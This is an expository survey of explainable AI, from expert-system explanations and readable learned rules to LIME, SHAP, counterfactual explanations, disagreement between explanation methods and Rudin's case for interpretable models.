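Swartout and his colleagues continued this work at the University of Southern California in a project called Explainable Expert Systems. The new framework recorded more of a program's design, including the definitions of its terms and the trade-offs between methods. XPLAIN had not dealt with confusion over terms, even though one user in the 1979 trials was unsure whether "stable" kidney function could include steadily abnormal function.

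The researchers also began to treat explanation as a conversation. *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) describes a program that plans each reply and records the reply's goal, the strategy used to achieve it, and any assumptions made about the user. If the user misunderstands or asks an ambiguous follow-up question, the program uses this record to determine what to clarify.

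### Fitting the explanation to the reader

A justification that helps a student may be tedious for a specialist. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a prototype in which users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. The prototype's builders scored every concept for complexity and for importance. By default, the program mentioned concepts whose complexity lay between the user's expertise and two points above it. It always included both ends of a causal chain and any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's expertise.

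In one example, the program explains how hyperparathyroidism, an overactive parathyroid gland, causes kidney stones. The full chain has eight concepts. A user at level 3 learns only that hyperparathyroidism raises the calcium in the blood and that this causes stones. If the user asks for more detail, the program adds the breakdown of bone (complexity 6) and calcium in the urine (7). A user at level 6 sees both from the start, along with the cells that break down the bone (8). High blood calcium has a complexity of only 3, but the program still mentions it to this user because its importance is 8.

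These explanations leave out steps but don't invent any, so they remain faithful to the chain. However, they also leave out the uncertainty. The link between calcium in the urine and calcium-based stones has a certainty factor of only 0.5 in the network, yet users at both levels read that one thing "is caused by" another.

The prototype was more careful when reasoning from an effect back to a cause. In another example, a user asks why bilirubin compounds in the fluid around a fetus suggest that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. The program describes the mechanism, then warns that the conclusion is less certain because the mother's blood might have entered the fluid through an injury or an earlier test. A doctor can check for both, so the explanation gives grounds to reject the conclusion as well as to accept it.

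### Should an explanation follow the program's own path?

Besides leaving things out, teachers sometimes give explanations that are false. Medical students have long learned to think of bacteria as "eating glucose", which helps them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited this explanation, but the rule is still correct.

Swartout considered giving programs a similar freedom, under the heading "Telling White Lies". The old Digitalis Advisor cut the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold. A newer version varied the cut according to how low the potassium was. Swartout suggested that a program could present the simple threshold first, because it is easier to understand, and then correct it by using a record of the changes to explain what the program really does. XPLAIN did not do this.

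Wick and Thompson (1989) went further in *Reconstructive Explanation*, arguing that existing explanations were little more than traces of a program's reasoning. Such traces suited the engineers who maintained a system much better than the people who used it. A good explanation often has to reorganize the reasoning substantially and add knowledge that supports the result. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem, to be solved using knowledge of the subject as well as the program's line of reasoning.

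Wick distinguishes this line of reasoning from the line of explanation, the account the user receives. A reconstructive explainer takes some elements of what the program did and looks for plausible connections between them, which may differ from those the program used. Other researchers adopted the approach. Kühn and Birk (1993), for example, applied it to manufacturing in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*.

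Wick defends the approach by comparing it with how people explain themselves. Experts remember only part of how they solved a problem, so when someone asks, they fill the gaps with other knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks. He suggests this freedom may be one reason human explanations are so good. His account is consistent with the trouble the physicians had justifying their own rules to Clancey's group.

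Reconstruction has practical advantages too. If a program's method is too complicated for its users, the explainer can substitute a simpler one that supports the same answer, so the designers are free to choose whatever method works best. Wick also thought that reconstruction could expose mistakes in rules that a program had learned from experience, because trying to justify such a rule might reveal exceptions that the learning process had missed.

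The objection to reconstructive explanation is that users no longer find out how the program reached its answer. Suppose a program recommends sending home a young pneumonia patient with asthma and normal blood pressure, relying on the learned rule that asthma is a sign of low risk. A reconstructive explainer using a medical textbook could find good reasons why youth and normal blood pressure suggest low risk. It would find none for asthma, and might leave asthma out. The doctor would then read a medically sensible argument and miss the dangerous rule, which a rule trace would have shown.

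Such an explanation is plausible, meaning it sounds convincing whether or not it is faithful. Wick acknowledges that reconstruction raises "difficult issues", but he does not resolve this one in his article.

The seriousness of the objection depends on what the user needs to know. An engineer who wants to repair the program needs its actual reasoning, and so does a doctor who wants to predict where it will fail, because an argument built by another method reveals little about the program's weaknesses. But for a doctor deciding about a single patient, an independent argument from medical knowledge can be evidence that the advice is right.

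That evidence is useful only if the explainer sometimes fails to find an argument when the advice is wrong, and reports this to the user. An explainer that can produce a convincing case for any answer doesn't help the user choose between answers. This problem became more pressing once language models began to write explanations.

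## Can people understand rules that a machine learned from examples?

A designer can avoid the risks of a reconstructed explanation by showing users the learned rules. Like MYCIN's traces, this explanation is faithful, but it is useful only if people can follow the rules. ID3 and similar programs choose the questions in a decision tree using a calculation that doesn't measure how easy the tree is to understand, so an accurate tree can still mean little to an expert.

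### How an accurate tree becomes unreadable

ID3 chooses its questions using entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is, which depends only on how many cases of each class the group contains. Eight cases, four positive and four negative, have an entropy of 1 bit. If a question divides them into two groups of four, one with three positives and the other with one, each group has an entropy of 0.811 bits, so the gain is 0.189 bits. A question about blood pressure and one about the last digit of the patient's phone number have the same gain if they divide the cases in the same way.

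Small trees are usually easy to read. *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983), an Edinburgh doctoral thesis, illustrates ID3 with a tree for deciding whether to take an umbrella. The tree recommends one only if the weather is wet and the person has no shelter and is not already soaked.

Shapiro also applied ID3 to a chess endgame in which White has a king and a pawn, Black has only a king, and it is Black's turn. There are 83,622 legal positions, and a complete table recorded which of them White wins. Using more than 30 features of the position, ID3 produced trees that classified every position correctly. Shapiro varied the program's settings and obtained 128 such trees, which did not all use the same features. A player who read two of them to find out why White was winning could therefore find different reasons, each an accurate account of how that tree classified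 the position.

A small change in the examples can also produce a very different tree. Bloomfield notes that adding one example to Expert-Ease's training set could change the tree substantially, so that it tested attributes the old tree ignored. Users who had learned to read the old tree would then have to start again.

Shapiro uses a steel mill to show what can happen when operators do not understand an automated system. In 1975 productivity at the Hoogovens hot strip mill dropped abruptly, and investigators asked whether a newly installed control system was responsible. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand the theory behind the control programs, so they intervened only when things were obviously going wrong. By then it was too late, and productivity fell below that of plants with traditional controls.

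### The human window and structured induction

*Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (Michie, 1982) discusses learned rules in terms of a "human window", the range of descriptions that a person can both remember and work through. *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) describes a chess program by Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories that played king and queen against king and rook from a table of four million positions. This program falls outside the window because nobody could memorize the table. A short program that searches many moves ahead takes up little memory, but it also falls outside the window because it needs more calculation than anyone can do in their head.

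Shapiro set a similar standard for his chess rules, which he called "brain-compatible". A person had to be able to understand the rule and also check it mentally on any example. His method for meeting this standard, structured induction, divides the problem before any learning takes place:

1. The expert lists the features that matter most to the decision.
2. A programmer writes code for the features that are simple enough. Each of the others becomes a subproblem with its own list of features, and the expert continues dividing until the programmer can code everything.
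3. Starting with the lowest subproblems, the expert supplies examples and ID3 induces a small tree for each. The expert tries the tree on new examples and corrects it until satisfied.
4. Each finished tree gets a meaningful name and serves as a single feature one level up.

Shapiro tried this on an endgame he could not find in any chess book he consulted. White has a king and a pawn one square from promotion, Black has a king and a rook, and it is White's turn. There are 209,718 legal positions. The experts began with the idea that White wins unless something delays the promotion and Black can exploit the delay. The possible delays, such as a check or a threat of checkmate, became subproblems. Shapiro allowed no more than seven features in any tree and tried to keep the code for each feature to one screen. The finished rule had nine trees on four levels, with 108 nodes altogether.

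The experts worked without a table of correct answers. A complete table later showed that the rule built from their 325 examples misclassified only 15 positions. Shapiro corrected these in two hours, whereas equally subtle errors had earlier taken about twenty times as long. A new explanation facility helped him by printing each question in the rule with its answer for a given position, so that an expert could see which feature was wrong. Comparing the rule with the table also exposed an error in the table, where a stalemate was listed as a win for White.

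Making the rules readable did little harm to their accuracy or speed. In the simpler endgame, the structured rule was as accurate as the single large trees and took 19.1 milliseconds per position, while the large trees averaged 23.9. Shapiro also found that he could shorten one subproblem's tree from 17 nodes to 13 by removing two features that dealt with special cases, and the shorter tree was still right in 99.998% of positions. He suggests leaving out such exceptions in harder problems to keep a rule within the human window. But a simplified rule is safe for someone taking its advice only if they can recognize the cases it leaves out.

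Much of the clarity came from the experts, who chose the subproblems, while ID3 only filled in the trees. Shapiro's results therefore show that a learned rule can be readable when it uses concepts its readers already have, but not that a program can find those concepts. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) addresses how to automate this part of the work.

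### Measuring whether a rule teaches anything

In 1988 Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. The weak criterion requires a program's predictions to improve as it gets more data. The strong criterion also requires the program to express what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. The ultra-strong criterion also requires it to teach its rules to people, who must then perform better than they would after studying the examples alone.

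Thirty years later, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues reported in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* that nobody had yet demonstrated the ultra-strong criterion, mainly because there was no agreed way to measure comprehension. They based their measure on school reading tests. People study a program briefly, then use it to classify new, randomly chosen cases without seeing it again. Their mean accuracy is the program's comprehensibility for that group. This is a simulation test, in which people predict a system's output.

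One sample program defines a relation called p in terms of another called p1. X has relation p1 to Y if X is Y's father or mother, and X has relation p to Y if X has relation p1 to some Z who has relation p1 to Y. The reader is told that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, and must decide whether John has relation p to Harry. He does, because p means "grandparent".

The relation p1, which means "parent", is an invented predicate, an intermediate concept that the learning program defines for itself. It plays much the same role as one of Shapiro's subproblems. Defining "great-grandparent" takes three rules with p1 and eight without it, one for each combination of fathers and mothers over three generations.

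In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students with some training in logic programming answered seven questions about each of four programs for the relations grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother", while others saw only the labels q1 and q2. Familiar words made the programs easier to understand. Students who worked out what a program meant also answered more questions correctly, although answering the questions may have helped them work out the meaning.

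The invented predicate helped students much less than one might expect from the number of rules it saved. The researchers found only a marginal benefit (p = 0.09), for "great-grandparent", among students who saw meaningless labels and answered the questions before naming the program. The program for "ancestor" was short but defined the relation partly in terms of itself. Students scored lowest on it, and only 32 of them named it correctly.

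The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion with 43 students. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a fictitious chemistry problem, and a learning program called Metagol learned the rules from examples. One group of 22 students first studied the examples and tried to find the rules themselves, but only one succeeded. The other 21 in that group averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven before reading Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterward. Some of that gain could have come from practice, but a separate group of 21 students who saw the rules without first attempting the problem averaged 4.33.

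The students therefore learned something from Metagol's rules that they could not learn from the examples. But the test was easier than the definition implies, because students in the first experiment saw the program again alongside the questions, and the second experiment followed a similar procedure. All the students had a background in logic, which most loan officers and doctors lack.

The measure also leaves out whether readers can recognize a wrong rule, which matters to anyone receiving advice. These experiments counted an answer as correct if it followed from the program. The hospital rule that linked asthma to a low risk of death would score very well, because anyone can apply it, including readers who do not know enough to reject it. Still, readers have to understand a rule before they can find a mistake in it.

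Later work by Muggleton's group showed that a learned rule can worsen people's performance even when it is correct. In experiments with simple two-player games, published in 2021, people who were given a machine-learned theory did better than people who learned without help if the theory stayed within certain limits on complexity, and worse if it exceeded them.

### Tables, trees, lists and sets

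The same learned pattern can appear in several formats. A decision table has a column for each condition and a row for each combination of values, and the reader looks up the row that matches the case. In a decision tree, the reader answers one question at a time. A decision list is a series of rules, each of which applies only if no earlier rule did. In a decision set, each rule applies independently of the others.

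In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues had people solve problems using tables, trees and rules. People answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables, and said tables were the easiest to use. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, add that larger models in that study led to slower and less accurate answers. They caution that the participants may have known little about the subject matter, which could have made the larger models harder to use.

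In 2016 Lakkaraju and colleagues compared decision sets with decision lists. People who read sets answered questions about what the model would predict faster and more accurately. When asked to describe a class in their own words, they were three times as accurate and wrote shorter descriptions. A plausible reason is that the fifth rule in a list means "if this condition holds and none of the previous four rules applied", but only the first half is written in the rule.

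Size also matters less than the kind of complexity. Lage and colleagues found in 2019 that new intermediate terms slowed readers the most, followed by greater length, and that repeated variables had the least effect. This may explain why invented predicates helped Muggleton's students so little, since an invented predicate shortens the text but gives the reader a new term to learn.

These experiments measured how well people could use a model, and results can differ when researchers ask which model people prefer. Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models learned from two data sets. The students found larger models more understandable for labor negotiations, which they were expected to know something about, and smaller ones more understandable for contact lenses, which they knew less about. In an earlier study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree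 because they were too short. The experts preferred explanations from a simple Bayesian program, which listed every attribute with its weight for or against the diagnosis, although Davis had doubted that physicians would learn much from a trace of Bayesian arithmetic.

### Are shorter rules more convincing?

People who build learning programs usually prefer short rules, partly because short rules tend to cover more cases and are less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. They often assume that users will also accept short rules more readily. Fürnkranz and colleagues questioned this assumption by separating a rule's comprehensibility from its plausibility, which they defined as how likely a user is to accept it.

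A rule can identify something without describing it well. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" picks out elephants, but a fuller description would mention their size, gray skin, tusks and big ears. Similarly, one clause of the learned rule for purple seed stain in soybeans identified the disease without mentioning purple.

The researchers tested whether people prefer longer rules by showing online workers pairs of learned rules, one short and one long, that covered similar numbers of cases. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, while the long rule required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. The workers chose the rule they found more plausible in each pair. The researchers then calculated how closely these choices followed rule length, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that people consistently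 favored longer rules.

| Subject of the rules | Correlation between length and plausibility |
|---|---|
| Mushrooms, poisonous or edible | 0.37 |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 |
| Traffic accidents by country | 0.05 |
| Film ratings | −0.01 |

Only the first two results were statistically significant, so the 1,002 judgments did not support the belief that people find short rules more convincing. The researchers chose subjects so that the workers could not reliably judge whether a rule was true, which means the workers preferred longer rules because of how they looked. A designer who added conditions to please such users could make wrong rules more acceptable as well as right ones.

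The preference may partly come from misreading "and". In logic, each added condition narrows a rule, but in "he invited friends and colleagues" the word widens the group. Someone who reads a rule this way will think a longer rule covers more cases. The researchers repeated the experiment with new workers who first had to pass a quiz on the logical meaning of "and". The correlation for cities disappeared (−0.03), while the one for mushrooms fell only to 0.28. In the mushroom experiment, 44% of people failed the entry quiz, up from 13% the first time, so the workers who remained may have differed in other ways too.

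*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) lists twenty habits of thought that could distort how people read rules. One is averaging probabilities that should be multiplied. If a case has a probability of 0.8 of meeting each of several independent conditions, it has a probability of 0.64 of meeting two of them and 0.51 of meeting three. Someone who averages will get 0.8 both times and miss that the third condition makes a match less likely. Another is confirmation bias, which leads an analyst to pick out the rules that support what they already believed. The review applies findings from general psychology to learned rules, and Kliegr and his colleagues acknowledge that most of these effects still need testing on people who read such rules.

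Fürnkranz and colleagues did test one of them, the tendency to ignore how many cases a rule is based on. They gave workers two figures for each rule about films: its confidence, the percentage of matching films it classified correctly, and its support, which reflects the number of films it is based on. One rule was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%, and another for 29 of 55, or 53%. The second rule has slightly higher confidence, but its margin of error by the usual formula is about 13 percentage points, compared with 3 for the first.

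The workers favored rules with higher confidence (a correlation of 0.24), but support, the number of cases behind a rule, made no detectable difference (−0.08). Kliegr and colleagues recommend replacing percentages with plain counts, such as "80 out of 100", because counts reduce errors in other tasks. But the workers had already seen the counts, in full sentences beside each rule, and showed no sign of using them. With only 160 judgments on one subject, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, support is one of the few signs of reliability that a printed rule can give a user who is deciding whether to follow it.

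## How are learned systems explained when nobody can read them?

A neural network stores what it learned in thousands or millions of numerical weights, and a random forest combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. Nobody can follow either by reading it, so an explanation has to be much smaller than the system. Explanation methods differ in what they leave out, and this determines which mistakes a user could catch.

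### Adding up the evidence

Some systems contain too many numbers to read but do only simple arithmetic with them. A naive Bayes classifier learns how common each class is and how often each feature occurs in each class, then multiplies these figures for a new case. Suppose a clinic's records contain one patient with a disease for every four without it, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. A new patient has three findings. The first is six times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 6. The second has a ratio of 0.5 and the third a ratio of 3:

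0.25 × 6 × 0.5 × 3 = 2.25

Odds of 2.25 to 1 correspond to a probability of 2.25/3.25, or 0.69.

It is hard to see how much each factor contributes to a product. Szafron, Greiner and colleagues, in *Explaining Naïve Bayes Classifications*, therefore display logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. In base 2, the same calculation is:

−2 + 2.585 − 1 + 1.585 = 1.17

Each term can now be drawn as a bar whose length shows how strongly a finding counts for or against the disease. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2012) defines the weight of evidence as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues built a more general explanation method on the same quantity.

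Szafron and colleagues built their display for Proteome Analyst, a program that predicts what a protein does from 1,259 features. For one *E. coli* protein, the program gave "transport and binding" a probability of 0.774 and "cellular processes" 0.188. The feature "inner membrane" added 8.1 to the first class and 5.4 to the second, an advantage of 2.7 for the first. Another feature favored the second class by 1.0. A biologist who thought this feature was decisive could see that the program had counted it and what had outweighed it. Poulin et al. (2006), in *Visual Explanation of Evidence with Additive Classifiers*, extended the display to other additive systems and let users try out changes to the data.

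Sums also make two cases easy to compare. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that the prior odds cancel, so the gap between two cases is the sum of the differences in their evidence. An applicant who asks why a similar applicant got a loan could therefore receive an exact answer.

The bars faithfully represent the calculation because they are the terms it adds up, but the calculation can still be wrong. *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (2023) stresses that the sum is valid only if the features are independent within each class. If the clinic records the third finding under two names, its ratio of 3 is counted twice, and the display shows two strong pieces of evidence instead of one. The odds rise to 6.75 and the probability to 0.87, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient.

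### Growing a tree that imitates a network

A neural network's calculation does not separate into one term per feature. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treated the explanation of a network as a second learning problem. Their program, TREPAN, grows a decision tree that predicts the network's answers instead of the true ones:

1. The network classifies the training examples, and its answers become the classes that the tree must learn.
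2. Before choosing each question, TREPAN makes up further cases that satisfy the tree's earlier conditions. It draws each feature's value from the range in the training data and runs the network on the result. It considers at least 1,000 cases per question, whereas an ordinary tree learner runs short of examples in the lower branches.
3. It expands the branch with the most to gain, multiplying the share of cases that reach the branch by the share on which tree and network still disagree.
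4. It stops at a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

A question in the tree can test whether at least two of three conditions are true. Questions like this keep the tree small but are harder to read.

Craven and Shavlik measured how often TREPAN's trees matched the true classes (accuracy) and how often they matched the network's answers (fidelity). They compared TREPAN with Quinlan's C4.5, a successor to ID3 that learned directly from the examples.

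| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, they averaged 10 questions and C4.5's averaged 155.

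On promoters, however, the tree and the network gave different answers in about one case in seven. A user can find these cases by running both. Cases where the two give the same answer but rely on different features are harder to detect, because fidelity measures only whether the answers match.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

A small decision tree cannot match a complicated system on every input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that describes the system's behavior only near one case. This produces a local explanation, which explains one particular output. To explain how a system classified a document, LIME deletes random words to make thousands of variants and runs the system on each. It then fits a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the system's outputs, giving more weight to the variants that most resemble the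 original. The user sees a short list of words, each with a weight for or against the classification.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimizes two quantities together:

ξ(x) = argmin [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here *x* is the case, *f* is the system, *z* is a variant of the case, and *z′* is the list of words that remain in that variant. L adds up the simple model's squared errors. The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), which shrinks as the distance D between the variant and the case grows. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues made infinite for any text model with more than a set number of words.

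"Why Should I Trust You?: Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" tested LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and was right on 94% of held-out posts. For one post, the explanation listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. Testing on held-out posts did not expose the fault because those posts had the same kind of headers.

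To test fidelity, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to readable models that used at most ten features per case, so they knew which features LIME should find. It recovered more than 90% of them. This is encouraging, but people need LIME for much more complex models.

LIME can explain a decision only in terms of its building blocks. For images, these are patches that it hides and restores, so it cannot explain a system that calls a photograph "retro" because the whole picture is sepia. If the system's behavior changes direction sharply even among inputs close to the case being explained, no straight-line model will fit, although LIME can estimate how bad the fit is and report it to the user. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the straight-line model can also output any number, including "probabilities" above 1. Fitting it to log-odds avoids this, but then the weights no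 longer describe changes in the probability that the user sees.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

LIME's designers chose its distance weights by rule of thumb. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) instead uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Its method, SHAP, treats the features as the players and the system's output as the payoff.

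Suppose a lending system gives an applicant a score of 10 when it is given no information, 30 when given only income, 20 when given only job history, and 60 when given both. Income adds 20 points if it comes first (30 − 10) and 40 if it comes second (60 − 20), so its average contribution is 30. Job history adds 10 or 30, an average of 20. The two contributions add up to the 50-point rise from 10 to 60.

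With more features, the Shapley value of feature *i* averages over every order in which the features could arrive:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to S.

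Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that give each feature a numerical contribution and add the contributions up, only Shapley values have three properties. First, the contributions add up to the output. Second, a missing feature contributes zero. Third, if a system changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination of features, its contribution does not fall. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee the first or third property.

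The proof doesn't specify how to leave a feature out. Most systems cannot run with a blank input, so SHAP averages the output over values the feature might have had. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact calculation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical versions take samples and often assume that the features are independent. As a result, they may combine an applicant's real age of 19 with somebody else's 30 years of employment, and the system's score for that combination means very little.

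A single number per feature also doesn't show how features work together. In the lending example, income alone adds 20 points and job history alone adds 10. The remaining 20 points appear only when both are known, and the formula gives half to each. A loan officer who sees "income: +30" could wrongly conclude that income alone would add 30 points.

### Finding the smallest change that flips the outcome

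A rejected loan applicant may not care how much each input contributed to the lender's decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling applicants what would have led to a different decision. In its example, a lender refused a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. The method searches for the input closest to the real one that produces the desired output, with every other variable held constant.

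Which counterfactual is closest depends on the measure of distance. Imagine a system that adds the applicant's income in thousands of pounds to five points for every year in the same job, and approves totals of 60 or more. Someone with £30,000 and three years scores 45, and would be approved with either another £15,000 or another three years. Which change is smaller depends on how the designer compares pounds with years. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving several counterfactuals and considering which variables the person can change.

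Anyone with access to the system can check a counterfactual by running the altered case, which is one advantage it has over a surrogate. But a counterfactual describes only the system, not the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who considers a person trustworthy because they are a Capricorn. If a lending system had learned the same pattern, the counterfactual "a different birthday would have changed the decision" would be true, and useful for a loan officer to know.

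But the officer learns this only if the method happens to select the birthday. The pneumonia system, for example, had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. The counterfactual "without asthma, this patient would be high-risk" would alert almost any doctor to the problem. But if a slightly lower blood pressure would also have changed the rating, the method might report that instead, and the doctor would see nothing wrong.

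### Showing similar past cases

The last approach is to show users the training examples. Proteome Analyst's display lets a user list every training protein that has a given feature. A biologist might expect the feature "inner membrane" to favor cellular processes over transport and binding. The list shows that 32 training proteins with that feature are in the transport and binding class and only 6 are in the cellular processes class. Five of those 6 also have the feature "protein transport", compared with 1 of the 32, so the biologist can see what was unusual about the 6.

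Such a list also lets the user check the labels. While using the program to examine a prediction about an *E. coli* sequence, one of Szafron's colleagues found that three of the training examples from yeast had the wrong class. None of the other methods would have revealed this directly, because they treat the examples as correct.

Showing similar past cases explains some systems more faithfully than others. Some systems decide by finding the most similar past cases and copying their outcome, so those cases are the actual grounds for the decision. For a neural network, a separate program has to choose the "similar" cases, and its measure of similarity may be very different from the network's. Researchers disagree about whether systems that copy past cases are readable. Craven and Shavlik mention them as opaque systems that TREPAN could explain, while Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University,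 counts reasoning from cases among the readable methods.

Past cases can also reinforce a mistake. A doctor who looked up earlier pneumonia patients with asthma would find that most had survived, which would seem to confirm the low risk rating unless the records showed that they had received intensive care.

### Which question does each method answer?

MYCIN's users could ask WHY the program needed a fact, HOW it had reached a conclusion, and why it had not reached another. The newer methods cover some of these questions better than others.

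| Explanation | Question it answers | Nearest equivalent in MYCIN |
|---|---|---|
| Additive evidence | How did the findings combine to give this output? | HOW |
| Extracted tree | How does the system decide in general? | A typed request for its rules |
| LIME | Which features matter for cases close to this one? | HOW, approximately |
| Shapley values | How did each feature move the output from its average? | None |
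| Counterfactual | Why not the other outcome, and what would change it? | "Why not" questions |
| Past cases | Which examples does the advice come from? | None |

MYCIN's WHY, which justified the system's questions, has disappeared because learned systems usually receive all the facts at once and ask none. "Why not" is now answered with a counterfactual, which gives a change to the facts that would alter the decision but, unlike MYCIN's replies, does not identify any step in the reasoning. No method in the table explains why a pattern holds in the world, which Swartout's XPLAIN could do because it had a model of causes.

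Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that most methods explain only the output. Their bank of 112 questions covers every stage from the data to the quality of the finished model. Clinicians and road-safety managers, for example, also want to know whether the data are trustworthy in all conditions, and they cannot learn this from a list of influential features.

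### When explanations of the same output conflict

LIME, SHAP and several related methods produce a list of features with scores, so a user can run two of them on the same case and compare the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods, and 21 had often encountered conflicting explanations. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in the other.

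The researchers then used four data sets to compare six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four that calculate how sensitive a network's output is to each input. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two of the sensitivity methods had a correlation of only 0.001 at the level of pixels.

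Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either applied a personal rule of thumb, such as choosing a favorite method, or said they did not know.

Two conflicting explanations can both be correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many methods calculate different quantities, so they should not be expected to agree. For example, the 2023 derivation of Shapley values for naive Bayes shows that a feature's value is its weight of evidence minus the average weight across the population. If a finding has a weight of 1.0 and the average is 1.5, a display of weights shows +1.0 and a display of Shapley values shows −0.5. Both are correct, but a doctor who sees only the Shapley value could think that the finding counted against the disease.

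When two methods give conflicting explanations, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends first checking that they explain the same output, use the same features and treat missing information in the same way. Any conflict that remains is a sign of instability. Even a single method can give different results. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes how the results of methods that compare an input with a baseline can depend strongly on which baseline the analyst chooses. *GRANITE* (2026) traces conflicts to how methods hide features and count joint effects, and it searches for groups of cases where the explanations agree.

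Systems can differ too, even when their advice is the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction, across 20 data sets. In 76.8% of the comparisons, the models' three most important features differed in at least one place, and in 8.0% they had none in common. On census data about income, sex could be among one model's top three features but not another's. An auditor looking for discrimination would flag the first model and pass the second, although their predictions were the same. The explanation method gave identical scores when rerun on the same model, so the differences came from the models, which had learned different patterns, much as Shapiro's 128 chess trees had.

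One response to disagreement between explanation methods is to reduce it during training. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains networks for this agreement as well as for accuracy. That would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Developers can also make explanations misleading on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that discriminated by race or sex, yet both methods produced harmless-looking explanations for them. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this manipulation. Until a defence proves reliable, an explanation that shows no discrimination is weak evidence that a system is fair if it comes from a company with something to hide.

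### Should anyone use a system they cannot read?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that these problems are a reason to build readable systems instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched a system perfectly could replace it, so any explanation needed alongside the system must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation matches the system 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and a user who cannot tell which ones has no good reason to trust it for any case.

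A surrogate can match a system's answers and still give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a system predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A surrogate could predict the system's answers quite well using race, and a defendant could then be told that race was the reason, even though the system didn't use it. Rudin believes that journalists at ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, and suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

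The argument depends partly on readable systems being nearly as accurate as unreadable ones, and Rudin maintains that they usually are when records have meaningful features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a short list of rules learned by a program called CORELS was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. Human experts designed COMPAS and its owner keeps it secret, so the comparison is stronger evidence against secrecy than against neural networks.

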